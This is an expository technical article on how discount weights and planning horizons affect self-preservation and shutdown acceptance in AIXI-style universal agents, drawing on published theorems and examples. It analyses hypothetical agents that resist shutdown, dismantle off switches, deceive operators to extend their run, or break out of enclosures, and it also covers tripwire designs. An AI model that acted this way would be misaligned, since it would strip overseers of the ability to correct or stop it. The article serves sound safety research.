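# How planning horizon and discounting affect self-preservation in AIXI-style universal agents

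## Universal agents, discounting and what death means to them

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent that learns any computable environment (one whose behaviour some program could reproduce) and acts to maximise its expected reward. The standard example is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) built in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* from two older theories, Solomonoff induction and sequential decision theory. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction from the 1960s that favours simple explanations. Sequential decision theory finds the best course of action when the probabilities are known. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists study it as a limiting case. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still treat it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though they concede a significant gap between the theory and AI practice.

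AIXI is defined to maximise a stream of rewards, and survival is not part of the definition. But an agent that has stopped running collects no further reward, so continuing to run often earns it more. Self-preservation in this setting means only that the agent picks an action that keeps it running over one that ends it. The strength of this preference depends on how heavily the agent weighs the rewards it would lose. An agent that counts only the next reward will accept being shut down afterwards in exchange for any increase in that reward, however small. An agent that counts the next million rewards equally will require a much larger increase.

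### The cycle and the three agents

At each step $t$, the agent performs an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t}$ consists of all actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ picks an action for every possible history. An environment $\nu$ gives each possible percept a probability $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, which depends on the history and the latest action.

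In these environments, unlike those in most textbook reinforcement learning (the branch of AI concerned with learning from reward), mistakes can be permanent. Textbook theory often assumes that the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) objects that this is not true of the real world, where someone who loses an arm does not get it back. Death is the extreme case, and a theory that assumes every mistake is recoverable cannot represent it.

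The simplest of the three agents is AIμ, which knows the true environment $\mu$ from the start:

$$\pi^{\mu}(h_{<t}) := \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\mu}^{\pi}(h_{<t})$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the value of a policy, meaning its expected discounted reward, defined exactly below. One can picture the calculation as a tree in which the agent lists the percepts that might follow each action, the next actions available after each percept, and so on up to its horizon. It then works backwards, averaging over percepts and choosing the best action at each step. Because AIμ has nothing to learn, it is the agent best suited to studying what an agent prefers separately from what it believes.

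AIξ does not know $\mu$. It starts with a class $\mathcal M$ of candidate environments, gives each candidate a weight, and predicts with the weighted average, a Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w_\nu(h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

It then acts as AIμ does, with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability the candidate assigned to that percept, divided by the probability the whole mixture assigned to it, so candidates that predicted well gain weight relative to the rest.

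AIXI is AIξ with a very large class and a particular set of starting weights. In the formulation that Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use, the class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and the starting weights are

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. One more bit of program halves the weight. Since AIμ, AIξ and AIXI all maximise the same kind of value, a change in discounting changes the goal of all three in the same way. They differ only in their beliefs.

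### Value and the tail sum

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the value of taking action $a_t$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on in a recursive form:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t}\bigl(\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V_\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})\bigr)\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

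The discount weight $\gamma_k$ is the weight on the reward at step $k$, and the tail sum $\Gamma_t$ is the total weight from step $t$ onward. The agent's value at step $t$ is the reward $r_t$ weighted by $\gamma_t$, plus the value of the longer history $h_{1:t}$ weighted by $\Gamma_{t+1}$, averaged over the possible percepts and divided by $\Gamma_t$. Martin and colleagues print $\Gamma_t$ as the sum of the weights from step 1 to step $t$, which must be a slip, because the recursion requires $\gamma_t + \Gamma_{t+1} = \Gamma_t$ and only the tail sum has that property. Leike and Hutter (2015) define $\Gamma_t$ as the tail sum in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

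Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ makes the value a weighted average of rewards, so an agent with a constant reward of 0.3 has a value of 0.3 at any age. Some textbooks leave the division out. Values then range up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1 in the common case where each step of delay multiplies the weight by $\gamma$, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. The division doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because at any given step it divides the value of every action by the same number.

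A different choice of definition does matter for an agent that can die. The older, iterative form picks an end point $m$, adds up the discounted rewards over all histories that reach $m$, and then lets $m$ grow without limit. Leike and Hutter pointed out that this amounts to conditioning on surviving forever. If the environment stops producing percepts after two steps, the rewards from those two steps drop out of the sum along with everything later. An agent that scored its prospects in this way would give no credit at all for a reward followed by death, and one could not sensibly ask it to trade reward against survival. The recursive form credits each reward when it arrives. (Leike and Hutter's own argument for it concerned computability. With the recursive form, an agent that always comes within some fixed margin of the best value is one that a program can approximate ever more closely,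 even with an infinite horizon.)

### Why someone has to choose a horizon

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of these agents, explains that rewards need weights because the unweighted total generally diverges. An agent that earns 1 per step forever and an agent that earns 0.5 per step forever both have an infinite total, so the totals can't show which did better.

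One solution is to stop counting reward at some step $m$. This works, but someone has to choose $m$, and Hutter observed that an agent's lifetime is often unknown in advance because people decide how long to run a system based on how well it performs.

Letting the horizon $m$ go to infinity can make an agent postpone reward forever. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent may take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and gets reward 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100, for a total reward of 100. Repeatedly working 2 days and resting 4 would give only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the best initial stretch of work, and an agent with an infinite lifetime works forever and gets no reward, the worst possible result. Hutter's 2006 paper gives a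 simpler example, in which the agent can collect a reward only once and receives $(k-1)/k$ if it does so at step $k$. Waiting one more step always gives slightly more, so an agent with an unlimited horizon never collects. Hutter headed his discussion of the problem with the remark that immortal agents are lazy, although "endlessly patient" might be a fairer description.

Average reward per step is no better. The rewards in any finite initial period have no effect on an infinite average, so an agent could do anything for its first thousand steps and still count as optimal. In many environments, the average also doesn't converge. Using weights with a finite sum avoids these problems. Leike and Hutter note that an optimal policy then exists in every environment of the class if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and percepts.

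Hutter considered the choice of weights the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. (The choice of reference computer for measuring program length also makes a difference, but he regarded it as slight.) He was undecided whether any sufficiently large horizon would do or whether the choice might turn out to be a central topic for planning in any AI system. More than twenty years later, Genewein and colleagues still list it among the things a designer must supply, because the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique solution when the task has no fixed end. The choice clearly matters for survival, since how much an agent will forgo to keep running depends directly on the weights, as the test below shows.

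Mortality can be a reason for discounting. Hutter wrote that if an agent has a constant probability $\gamma$ of surviving each cycle, it is appropriate to damp the reward at step $k$ by $\gamma^k$. Weights chosen for this reason already account for the risk of death, so adding a risk of death to the environment could count the same risk twice.

### Effective horizon and quasi-horizon

Two numbers summarise how far ahead a set of weights reaches. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which no more than half of the remaining weight is left:

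$$h_t^{\text{eff}} := \min\{h\ge 0 : \Gamma_{t+h}\le \tfrac12\,\Gamma_t\}$$

The one-half is a convention. Aslanides and colleagues use a general fraction $\varepsilon$, so an agent that plans only as far as its $\varepsilon$-effective horizon still accounts for a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the total weight. The quasi-horizon, $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t$, is the number of steps at the present step's weight that would add up to all the weight from now on.

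Hutter worked out both for five kinds of weights. In the table, $t$ is the agent's age in steps, $\delta$ is a positive constant, and ≈ marks approximations that become accurate at large $t$.

| Weights | $\gamma_t$ | $\Gamma_t$ | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | $m-t+1$ | $\frac12(m-t+1)$ | $m-t+1$ |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | $\frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}$ | $\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ |
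| Quadratic | $\frac{1}{t(t+1)}$ | $\frac1t$ | $t$ | $t+1$ |
| Power | $t^{-(1+\delta)}$ | ≈ $\frac1\delta t^{-\delta}$ | ≈ $(2^{1/\delta}-1)\,t$ | ≈ $\frac{t}{\delta}$ |
| Near-harmonic | $\frac{1}{t\ln^2 t}$ | ≈ $\frac{1}{\ln t}$ | ≈ $t^2$ | ≈ $t\ln t$ |

With finite weights, both horizons shrink as the end approaches. With geometric weights, they stay the same as the agent ages. At $\gamma=0.95$, the effective horizon is about 13.5 steps (14 in whole steps) and the quasi-horizon is 20. In the other three rows, both horizons grow with age. Hutter favoured quadratic weights because they don't require the designer to choose a time scale. He added that people of age $k$ years do not usually seem to plan much beyond the next $k$ years.

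All five rows assign a fixed weight to each absolute time step, so the agent keeps to its earlier plans. An agent that instead weights each step by its distance from the present can abandon plans it made earlier.

### Death as a state that pays nothing

Martin and colleagues define death as a trap, a state in which the environment returns the same percept at every later step, whatever the agent does. The observation in that percept doesn't matter, because the agent's actions no longer make a difference, but the reward determines the value of being dead. If the reward is 0, every later term in the value formula is 0, so the value of being dead is 0. The value is also 0 if the environment stops sending percepts, so that its probabilities sum to less than 1 (the shortfall is called the semimeasure loss). Martin and colleagues proved that a value-maximising agent behaves identically under the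 two descriptions.

How bad death is for the agent, at a value of 0, depends on the range of possible rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do in most of this literature, no outcome can be worth less than 0, so death is the worst outcome, tied with a life without any reward. If rewards were negative, death would be the best outcome.

The zero-reward death state was in the theory long before anyone called it death. In Hutter's HeavenHell example, the agent's first action sends it permanently either to a place where every reward is 1 or to hell, where every reward is 0. Hell is formally the same as the death state. Hutter meant the example to show a limit on learning: if the agent cannot tell beforehand which action leads where, no policy does well in both versions of the world, and the agent can no longer use anything it learns from a mistake. It therefore helps to study survival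 preferences in an agent that knows the consequences of its actions.

For AIμ, which knows the true environment, Martin and colleagues proved that with bounded, non-negative rewards the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if another action has a value above zero. This follows because the fatal action has a value of 0. The theorem assumes that the fatal action gives no reward, so it doesn't cover cases where the agent is offered a large reward for dying. In those cases, the agent's choice depends partly on the discount weights.

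### The test choice

The following simple example is this reference's own and builds on Hutter's definitions. At step $t$, an agent that knows its environment receives a one-time offer. It can take a bonus $b$ now and then shut down for good, or take nothing now and earn $r$ at every later step for as long as it runs. Nothing else threatens to shut it down.

If the agent takes the bonus, it collects $b$ at weight $\gamma_t$ and then enters the death state, which is worth 0. If it declines, it collects 0 at weight $\gamma_t$ and then has a future worth $r$, since a constant reward of $r$ has a value of $r$. The recursive formula gives

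$$V(\text{take the bonus})=\frac{\gamma_t\,b}{\Gamma_t},\qquad V(\text{keep running})=\frac{\Gamma_{t+1}\,r}{\Gamma_t}$$

The factor $\Gamma_t$ cancels, and the agent keeps running whenever

$$\frac{b}{r}<\frac{\Gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t}=\frac{\Gamma_t}{\gamma_t}-1$$

The right-hand side, the quasi-horizon minus one, is the largest one-time reward, measured in ordinary per-step rewards, that the agent will give up to keep running. At exactly this ratio the two actions tie, and the agent may take either. With $\gamma=0.95$, the quasi-horizon is 20 and the threshold is 19, so the agent turns down a bonus worth 18 ordinary steps but accepts one worth 20.

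The condition depends only on the ratio $b/r$, so the test works with rewards in the usual range. For example, a bonus of 1 and an income of 0.01 per step give a ratio of 100. If the agent's weights depend on when it makes the decision, the formula uses the weights for step $t$.

The immediate bonus needed to make an agent accept death depends on its quasi-horizon. Estimating it from the effective horizon would give a modest error for geometric weights but a very large one for some others. For example, with power weights and $\delta=0.1$, the table gives an agent of age 100 an effective horizon of about 102,300 steps, but its quasi-horizon is only about 1,000. Half of the agent's total weight lies beyond step 100,000, but it is spread so thinly that an immediate bonus worth a little over 1,000 steps of reward outweighs the agent's entire future. The agent would therefore accept death for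 far less reward than its long effective horizon suggests.

The condition extends to an agent that doubts the shutdown. Suppose an AIξ agent assigns probability $q$ to the hypothesis that taking the bonus ends its run, and otherwise expects to keep earning $r$. Taking the bonus then puts only a fraction $q$ of its future reward at stake, so the smallest bonus it would accept, in units of $r$, falls to $q\,\Gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$. This threshold can be low because the agent gives little weight to future rewards or because it believes it will probably survive, and an observer could not tell which from a single choice.

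Whether an agent avoids termination can depend on whether the reward arrives before or after it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment that is similar to the test choice. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a one-in-two chance that the run terminates before the reward arrives. With weights $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the safe policy is the better of the two. If the reward came before termination, always choosing action 2 would be worth 4/3 and would be the better policy. In the test choice, the bonus comes first and is certain. Under the same weights, the agent accepts shutdown for any bonus larger than a single step's ordinary reward.

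## An agent with a fixed lifetime

The simplest weights are equal for every reward up to a set step $m$ and zero afterwards. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives its agent a lifetime of this kind and explains that the agent "does not care what happens after that", since someone has presumably retired it by then. Any future beyond step $m$ therefore has a value of 0. The death state also has a value of 0, so the agent values running after step $m$ and being dead equally.

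In the test choice, the current weight is 1 and the weights still to come add up to $m-t$, so the price of survival is $m-t$, the number of counted steps that remain. With $m=1000$, the price is 999 at step 1. By step 990 it has fallen to 10, and a bonus worth 11 ordinary steps is enough to make the agent accept shutdown. The price is 1 at step 999 and 0 at step 1000, where any bonus will do, however small. (Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, count only the steps before $m$, which lowers each figure by one.)

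Fixed-lifetime discounting is time-consistent, so the agent's preferences don't change as the bonus it requires falls. At step 1 it can work out that it will accept a bonus of 11 at step 990, and its step-1 weights also favor accepting it. The agent therefore has no reason to restrict its later choices in advance.

If the offer stays open, the agent waits until its last step to accept. Suppose that at every step it can either earn $r$ or take a larger bonus $b$ and shut down. Taking the bonus at step $s$ gives it $b$ plus the income from earlier steps, so its total reward is highest at $s = m$. With $m = 1000$, the agent runs for 999 steps and takes the bonus at the thousandth.

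Ordinary trained agents with a time limit behave similarly. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small task in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives a reward of −1. The best policy is to stay put until the last step and then jump, and an agent that can see how much time remains can learn to do this. Pardo and colleagues also trained an agent to move Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, forward. Given the remaining time as an input, the agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end to get slightly farther. If the simulation had continued, the robot would have fallen, ending the run.

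Another of their tasks shows how risk-taking depends on the time left. A car is stuck in a queue and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches an exit. Waiting moves it forward one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking does so with probability 80% but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and then overtake if it hasn't exited. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away, assuming the car stays in place when it neither advances nor crashes. The risk of a crash matters at the earlier step because a crash would remove the car's chance to exit on the last step.

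### What the agent does when nothing counts

After step 1000 every weight is 0, so every action has the same value. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out an argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. He argues that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers the future where the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the press, and an agent that prefers the future where it is pressed will reliably cause the press. An agent past its lifetime has neither preference, so it has no reason to resist or seek shutdown.

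After step $m$, the agent must still act, and the tie-breaking rule determines what it does. Hutter suggested taking the first of the tied policies in alphabetical order, and Lattimore and Hutter allow any arbitrary rule. If the first action in alphabetical order were "disable the off switch", an agent using Hutter's rule would disable it despite gaining nothing. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown after step $m$ would have to write that into the tie-breaking rule.

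Unlike a fixed lifetime, other proposals for making an agent indifferent to shutdown can be upset by small incentives. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a scheme that gives the agent, on shutdown, whatever reward it would have expected from continuing. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which a machine learns what a person wants while working for them.) The paper points out that the agent will allow shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but has a reason to remove the button if it can gain slightly by using the parts. Past step $m$, such small losses and gains have weight 0, like everything else, so they give a fixed-lifetime agent no reason to prefer either option.

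An agent that counts reward only up to step $m$ has no reason to resist a shutdown after that step, though an earlier shutdown can reduce its total reward. Suppose that at step 500 the agent could earn a little more by dismantling a switch that its operators plan to use at step 1001, after its lifetime ends. It would dismantle the switch, because losing it would not reduce any reward the agent counts. The agent is equally indifferent to everything else its actions cause after step $m$, including harm to people, unless the harm also lowers a reward it receives by step $m$.

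### Whether the indifference spreads backwards

In some games, a known last round prevents cooperation in every round. Two players who would each gain by cheating in a single round may cooperate if they expect to meet again, because cheating now would lose them cooperation later. In the last round, there is no later cooperation to lose, so both cheat. They then have nothing to protect in the second-to-last round, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first. One might expect this reasoning to make an agent that is indifferent at step 1000 indifferent at step 999 as well, and so on back to step 1.

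The agent still has a reason to survive before step 1000, as we can see by working backwards. Rewards after step 1000 are worth 0, so at step 1000 the agent has nothing to lose. At step 999 it can still lose the reward of step 1000, which is worth $r$. At step 998 it has $2r$ to lose, and at step $t$ it has $(m-t)r$, where $m = 1000$. In the repeated game, the only reason to cooperate in one round was the prospect of cooperation in the next, so without cooperation in the last round there was none in any earlier round. Here each step has its own reward, which the agent collects whether or not it will care about surviving afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter proved more generally that, for any time-consistent weights, reasoning backwards from the end gives a policy as valuable as the agent's original plan.

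The indifference can start before step $m$ if the rewards run out early. If an agent finishes its task at step 900 and can earn nothing in the last hundred steps, surviving adds nothing to its total reward from step 900 onward.

However, the threat of shutdown can fail when the agent's lifetime is fixed. Suppose the operators rely on this threat to keep the agent from misbehaving, and both sides know $m$. The threat has no force at step 1000, so the operators would do better to switch the agent off after step 999. But then step 999 is the last step, and the threat has no force there either. If both sides carry this reasoning back to the first step, the operators never start the agent. The agent still prefers to survive throughout this argument, but the threat fails because the operators can't credibly promise to let it run until the end.

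### When the end is uncertain

A fixed lifetime $m$ requires the designer to know $m$ in advance. It also rules out studying how an agent performs as its age grows without limit, because the agent's age can't exceed $m$. Hutter turned to discounting in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* because he wanted to study that limit.

"Lifetime" can also mean two things. If $m$ is a cutoff written into the agent's goal, the agent earns nothing by running past it, so it is indifferent to being switched off at that point. If the goal is instead to collect reward for as long as the agent runs, and $m$ is only a guess about when people will switch it off, then the end date is a fact about the environment that the agent may be able to change. This agent is not indifferent to being switched off, and it might postpone the date by doing good work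 or by deceiving the operators.

Even with a cutoff, the agent has to know which step it has reached. If it might be past step $m$, that possibility has no influence on its choice, because both options are worth 0 there. The price of survival then depends only on the possibilities in which some lifetime is left:

$$\text{price}=\mathbb E\,[\,m-t \mid t\le m\,]$$

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that step 1000 has passed but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is at step 500. Its price of survival is 500, the same as if it were certain of being at step 500, so a small doubt about the time entirely removes its indifference to survival. AIXI can't have this doubt, because its history contains every cycle so far and it can count them, but a real machine might well have it after being copied or restored from a backup.

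Pardo and colleagues trained agents that couldn't observe the time. The time limit looks to such an agent like a random chance that the episode will end, and the chance it perceives in a given state depends on its own behaviour. The chance of ending in the starting state looks like $1/T$ if the agent stays there for all $T$ steps of an episode, and zero if it always leaves at once. In the task with the trap, such an agent's best policy is never to jump, unless the episode lasts only one step. On some simulated robots, agents without a clock or discounting learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying alive, because without knowing when the episode would end, they could never safely stop protecting themselves.

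The last difficulty is what counts as a step. In the theory, no action can change how steps are numbered, but in a machine someone has to implement the count. If the goal covers all rewards before a certain date, an agent that can run its cycles faster has a reason to do so, because it can then collect more rewards. If the goal covers a thousand cycles, the agent gains nothing by running them more slowly, but if they do run slowly, it may resist shutdown for much longer in ordinary time. A true fixed-lifetime agent would gain nothing by resetting the counter to zero at step 990, because its present weights give the extra steps no value. For the same reason, it would not try to stop someone else from resetting the counter. But an agent whose goal is to collect reward until the counter reads 1000 would have a strong reason to reset it.

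### A constant chance of ending

Often nobody can name the last step, but someone can estimate the chance that the agent will end at any given step. Suppose the agent continues from each step to the next with probability $\gamma$, whatever it does, and counts all rewards equally for as long as it runs. The chance that it is still running $j$ steps from now is $\gamma^j$, so its expected total reward is

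$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

where $r_{t+j}$ is the reward it would get at that step if still running. This is geometric discounting, although the agent doesn't prefer early rewards to late ones for their own sake. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, give the same result in continuous time. They describe the risk by a hazard rate $\lambda$, the rate at which the chance of survival shrinks, and obtain $\gamma=e^{-\lambda}$.

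A fixed end and a constant risk can also occur together. The price of survival is then the expected number of counted steps still to come:

$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots+\gamma^{m-t}=\frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{m-t})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $m=1000$, a 5% risk of ending at each step changes the price as follows.

| Step | Price with no risk | Price with a 5% risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 19.0 |
| 900 | 100 | 18.9 |
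| 990 | 10 | 7.6 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 |

For most of its life, the agent at risk behaves as if it had no end date, because it will probably die before reaching it. The end date affects its behavior only in the last few dozen steps.

Risk and discounting are equivalent only if the agent can't change the risk. For an agent that has no end date but expects a 5% risk of ending at every step, survival is worth 19 ordinary rewards. If it could cut the risk to 1%, survival would be worth 99, so it would give up as many as 80 ordinary rewards for the protection. An agent with $\gamma=0.95$ written into its goal and no risk of ending gives the same answer in the test choice, but it would give up nothing for protection because it has no risk to reduce.

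If the risk is constant but unknown, the agent has to average over its possible values, and the resulting discount curve falls more slowly than any geometric curve. Fedus and colleagues, following earlier work by Peter Sozou, show that one natural choice of beliefs about the risk gives a hyperbolic curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a more general family of such curves. The expected risk then varies over time, as the paper notes, because surviving for a long time is evidence that the risk is low.

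### With no end date at all

A designer who doesn't want to choose $m$ might try to let it grow without limit. The bonus needed to make the agent accept shutdown, $m-t$, then grows without limit too, so an agent with a steady reward would refuse any finite bonus. But the agent may not use the time it protects well. In Hutter's holiday example, where $\sqrt l$ consecutive days of work earn $l$ days off, it receives no reward during that time.

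An agent with a lifetime of $m$ days does best to work for the first $s$ days, where $s+s^2=m$, because the $s^2$ days of holiday then fill the rest of its life. For $m=110$, that is 10 days of work and 100 of holiday. Splitting the work into shorter stretches is worse because the holiday grows with the square of the stretch. Two stretches of 5 days earn only 50 days of holiday in total.

The share of its life that the agent spends working shrinks towards zero as its lifetime $m$ grows. With $m=10{,}100$, it works for 100 days, about 1% of its life, and rests for 10,000. With $m=1{,}001{,}000$, it works for 1,000 days, about 0.1%. But on any given day, such as day 500, every agent with a long enough lifetime is still working. Hutter defined the agent with no end date as one that takes, at each step, an action that remains optimal for arbitrarily large $m$. On every day, that action is to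 work, so the agent never rests.

During its ten days of work, the agent with $m=110$ would refuse any bonus for shutting down that was worth less than the 100 days of holiday ahead of it. With $m=10{,}100$ it would refuse anything below 10,000. The agent with no end date refuses every finite bonus, because a long enough lifetime always has a holiday worth more, but it receives no reward for continuing to run.

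Hutter didn't think this would happen in every environment. If an agent plays a series of separate games of limited length, its best move depends only on the current game, so extending the horizon beyond that game doesn't change the move. He conjectured that an unlimited horizon is also harmless in a wider range of environments, where events far apart in time don't depend too strongly on each other. The holiday example doesn't meet this condition, because a day's work can increase the agent's reward arbitrarily far in the future.

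The same thing happens in Hutter's simpler example, where the agent can collect a reward only once and gets $(k-1)/k$ if it collects at step $k$. With a fixed lifetime, the agent should wait until step $m$, even though waiting from step $k$ to step $k+1$ adds only $1/(k(k+1))$, which is less than 0.01 at step 10 and about 0.0001 at step 100. In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock posed the same puzzle by asking when one should drink a bottle of wine that gets better forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the passage.

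Now suppose the agent has no end date, and at step 2, when it could collect a reward of 0.5, someone offers it 0.99 to shut down at once. It refuses because, for any lifetime longer than 100 steps, waiting until the end would give it more than 0.99. It then waits forever and gets 0, which is worse by its own measure than shutting down.

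## An agent with geometric discounting

An agent with no end date can wait forever for a reward that keeps growing. Geometric discounting ends the waiting because each further step of delay multiplies the weight on a reward by a constant factor $\gamma<1$. In Hutter's example, the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is $(k-1)/k$ at step $k$. Waiting one more step increases the discounted reward only while $k^2(1-\gamma)<1$. An agent with $\gamma=0.95$ collects at step 5 and gets 0.8. With $\gamma=0.999$, it waits until step 32 and gets about 0.97.

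### The same price at every age

In the test choice, the price of survival is the weight still to come divided by the present weight:

$$\frac{\Gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t}=\frac{\gamma^{t+1}/(1-\gamma)}{\gamma^{t}}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The step number cancels, so the compensation the agent would need to accept shutdown doesn't depend on how long it has been running. It is 19 ordinary rewards for $\gamma=0.95$, 99 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 999 for $\gamma=0.999$. A fixed-lifetime agent with $m=1000$ also starts at 999, but its required compensation falls by one with every step and reaches 0 at the end. The agent with $\gamma=0.999$ still requires 999 at step one million and never becomes indifferent to shutdown, because it never gets closer to an end date.

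The agent also treats a standing offer differently from a fixed-lifetime agent. Suppose that at every step it can either earn $r$ or take a bonus $b$ and shut down. Accepting at once gives $b$, and accepting one step later gives $r+\gamma b$, so waiting is better whenever $b<r/(1-\gamma)$. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent accepts immediately or never, whereas a fixed-lifetime agent would work until its last step and then take the bonus. For $\gamma=0.95$ the threshold is 20 rewards, one more than in the test choice, because here an agent that declines also earns the present step's reward.

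Geometric weights depend only on how far away a reward is, since $\gamma^k/\gamma^t=\gamma^{k-t}$, but they never give the agent a reason to change its plans. Hutter notes, citing the economist Robert Strotz, that they are the only weights based on distance from the present for which this is true.

The bonus needed to make the agent accept shutdown is constant if the agent expects steady rewards. If its only prospect is a reward of 1,000 due in 200 steps, that reward has a discounted value of about 0.035 today at $\gamma=0.95$, so a bonus of 0.04 is enough to make the agent accept shutdown. Hutter remarked that an agent with this discount factor will not plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead, and that for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. A horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. An agent may therefore seem indifferent to its survival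 only because the reward it would survive to collect is too far in the future.

### Where zero lies on the reward scale

A future worth 19 rewards gives the agent a reason to keep running only if those rewards are positive. Theorem 7 of Martin and colleagues, under which AIμ avoids certain death, therefore requires that no reward be negative. The fatal action is worth 0 under any discount weights, so when no reward is negative, any action with a nonzero value is worth more.

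Theorem 8 covers the opposite case, in which every reward is negative. Any action that leaves some chance of another percept has a value below 0. The fatal action has a value of 0, so AIμ takes it. The rewards must be strictly negative, because an agent that could earn exactly 0 forever would have no reason to prefer death, though Martin and colleagues sometimes give the range as −1 to 0.

This is odd behaviour for a reward-maximiser. Normally, adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference to what an agent does, because every course of action gains equally. But the value of death stays at 0 when the other rewards move. If a designer adds $c$ to every reward in the test choice, including the zero that the agent gets this step if it declines, the agent keeps running whenever

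$$b<(r+c)\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the agent accepts death only for a bonus of at least 19. Lowering every reward by 1 makes it accept death for any bonus, and lowering them by 2 makes it willing to give up as much as 19 to die. At $\gamma=0.99$, these thresholds of 19, 0 and −19 become 99, 0 and −99. The zero point of reward therefore determines whether the agent prefers to live or die, and a higher discount factor increases how much reward it will give up to get its preference. A designer can remove the effect of shifting rewards by including death as an explicit state in the model and shifting its reward along with the others.

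Programmers have run into the same effect by accident in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers rewards from demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, tests for a common bug in which the software values the end of an episode at 0 regardless of its correct value. The agent then prolongs episodes if the learned rewards are positive and ends them early if they are negative.

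*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured how much this matters. With positive rewards, the agents kept episodes going until the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well in mazes where an episode could end only in success. In a task with several possible endings, they led to shorter episodes but a lower success rate, because agents ended the episode without finishing the task. These small trained agents were very different from AIμ, but the sign of the reward affected them as the theorems would suggest.

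### Agents built to prefer shutdown

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested using Theorem 8 to build a tripwire, a safety device that shuts an AI system down when it shows signs of dangerous ability. Designers usually have to specify in advance what trips the device, and a sufficiently intelligent system may find a way around that condition. An agent with negative rewards needs no such condition, because it would shut itself down as soon as it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Martin and colleagues also warned that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a serious design problem.

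*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea of giving an AI the main goal of shutting down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI runs inside a deliberately weak enclosure, which sits inside a much stronger one, and the off switch lies between the two. An AI capable enough to worry its makers gets out of the weak enclosure and switches itself off, while one that can't get out does the useful work.

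Conitzer describes several ways this could fail. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off. People might depend on it for years before it reaches the switch. Conitzer's informal proof of safety holds only if the designers foresee every dangerous capability, capabilities never make a sudden large jump, the AI presses the switch at once, and its developers then stop building stronger systems.

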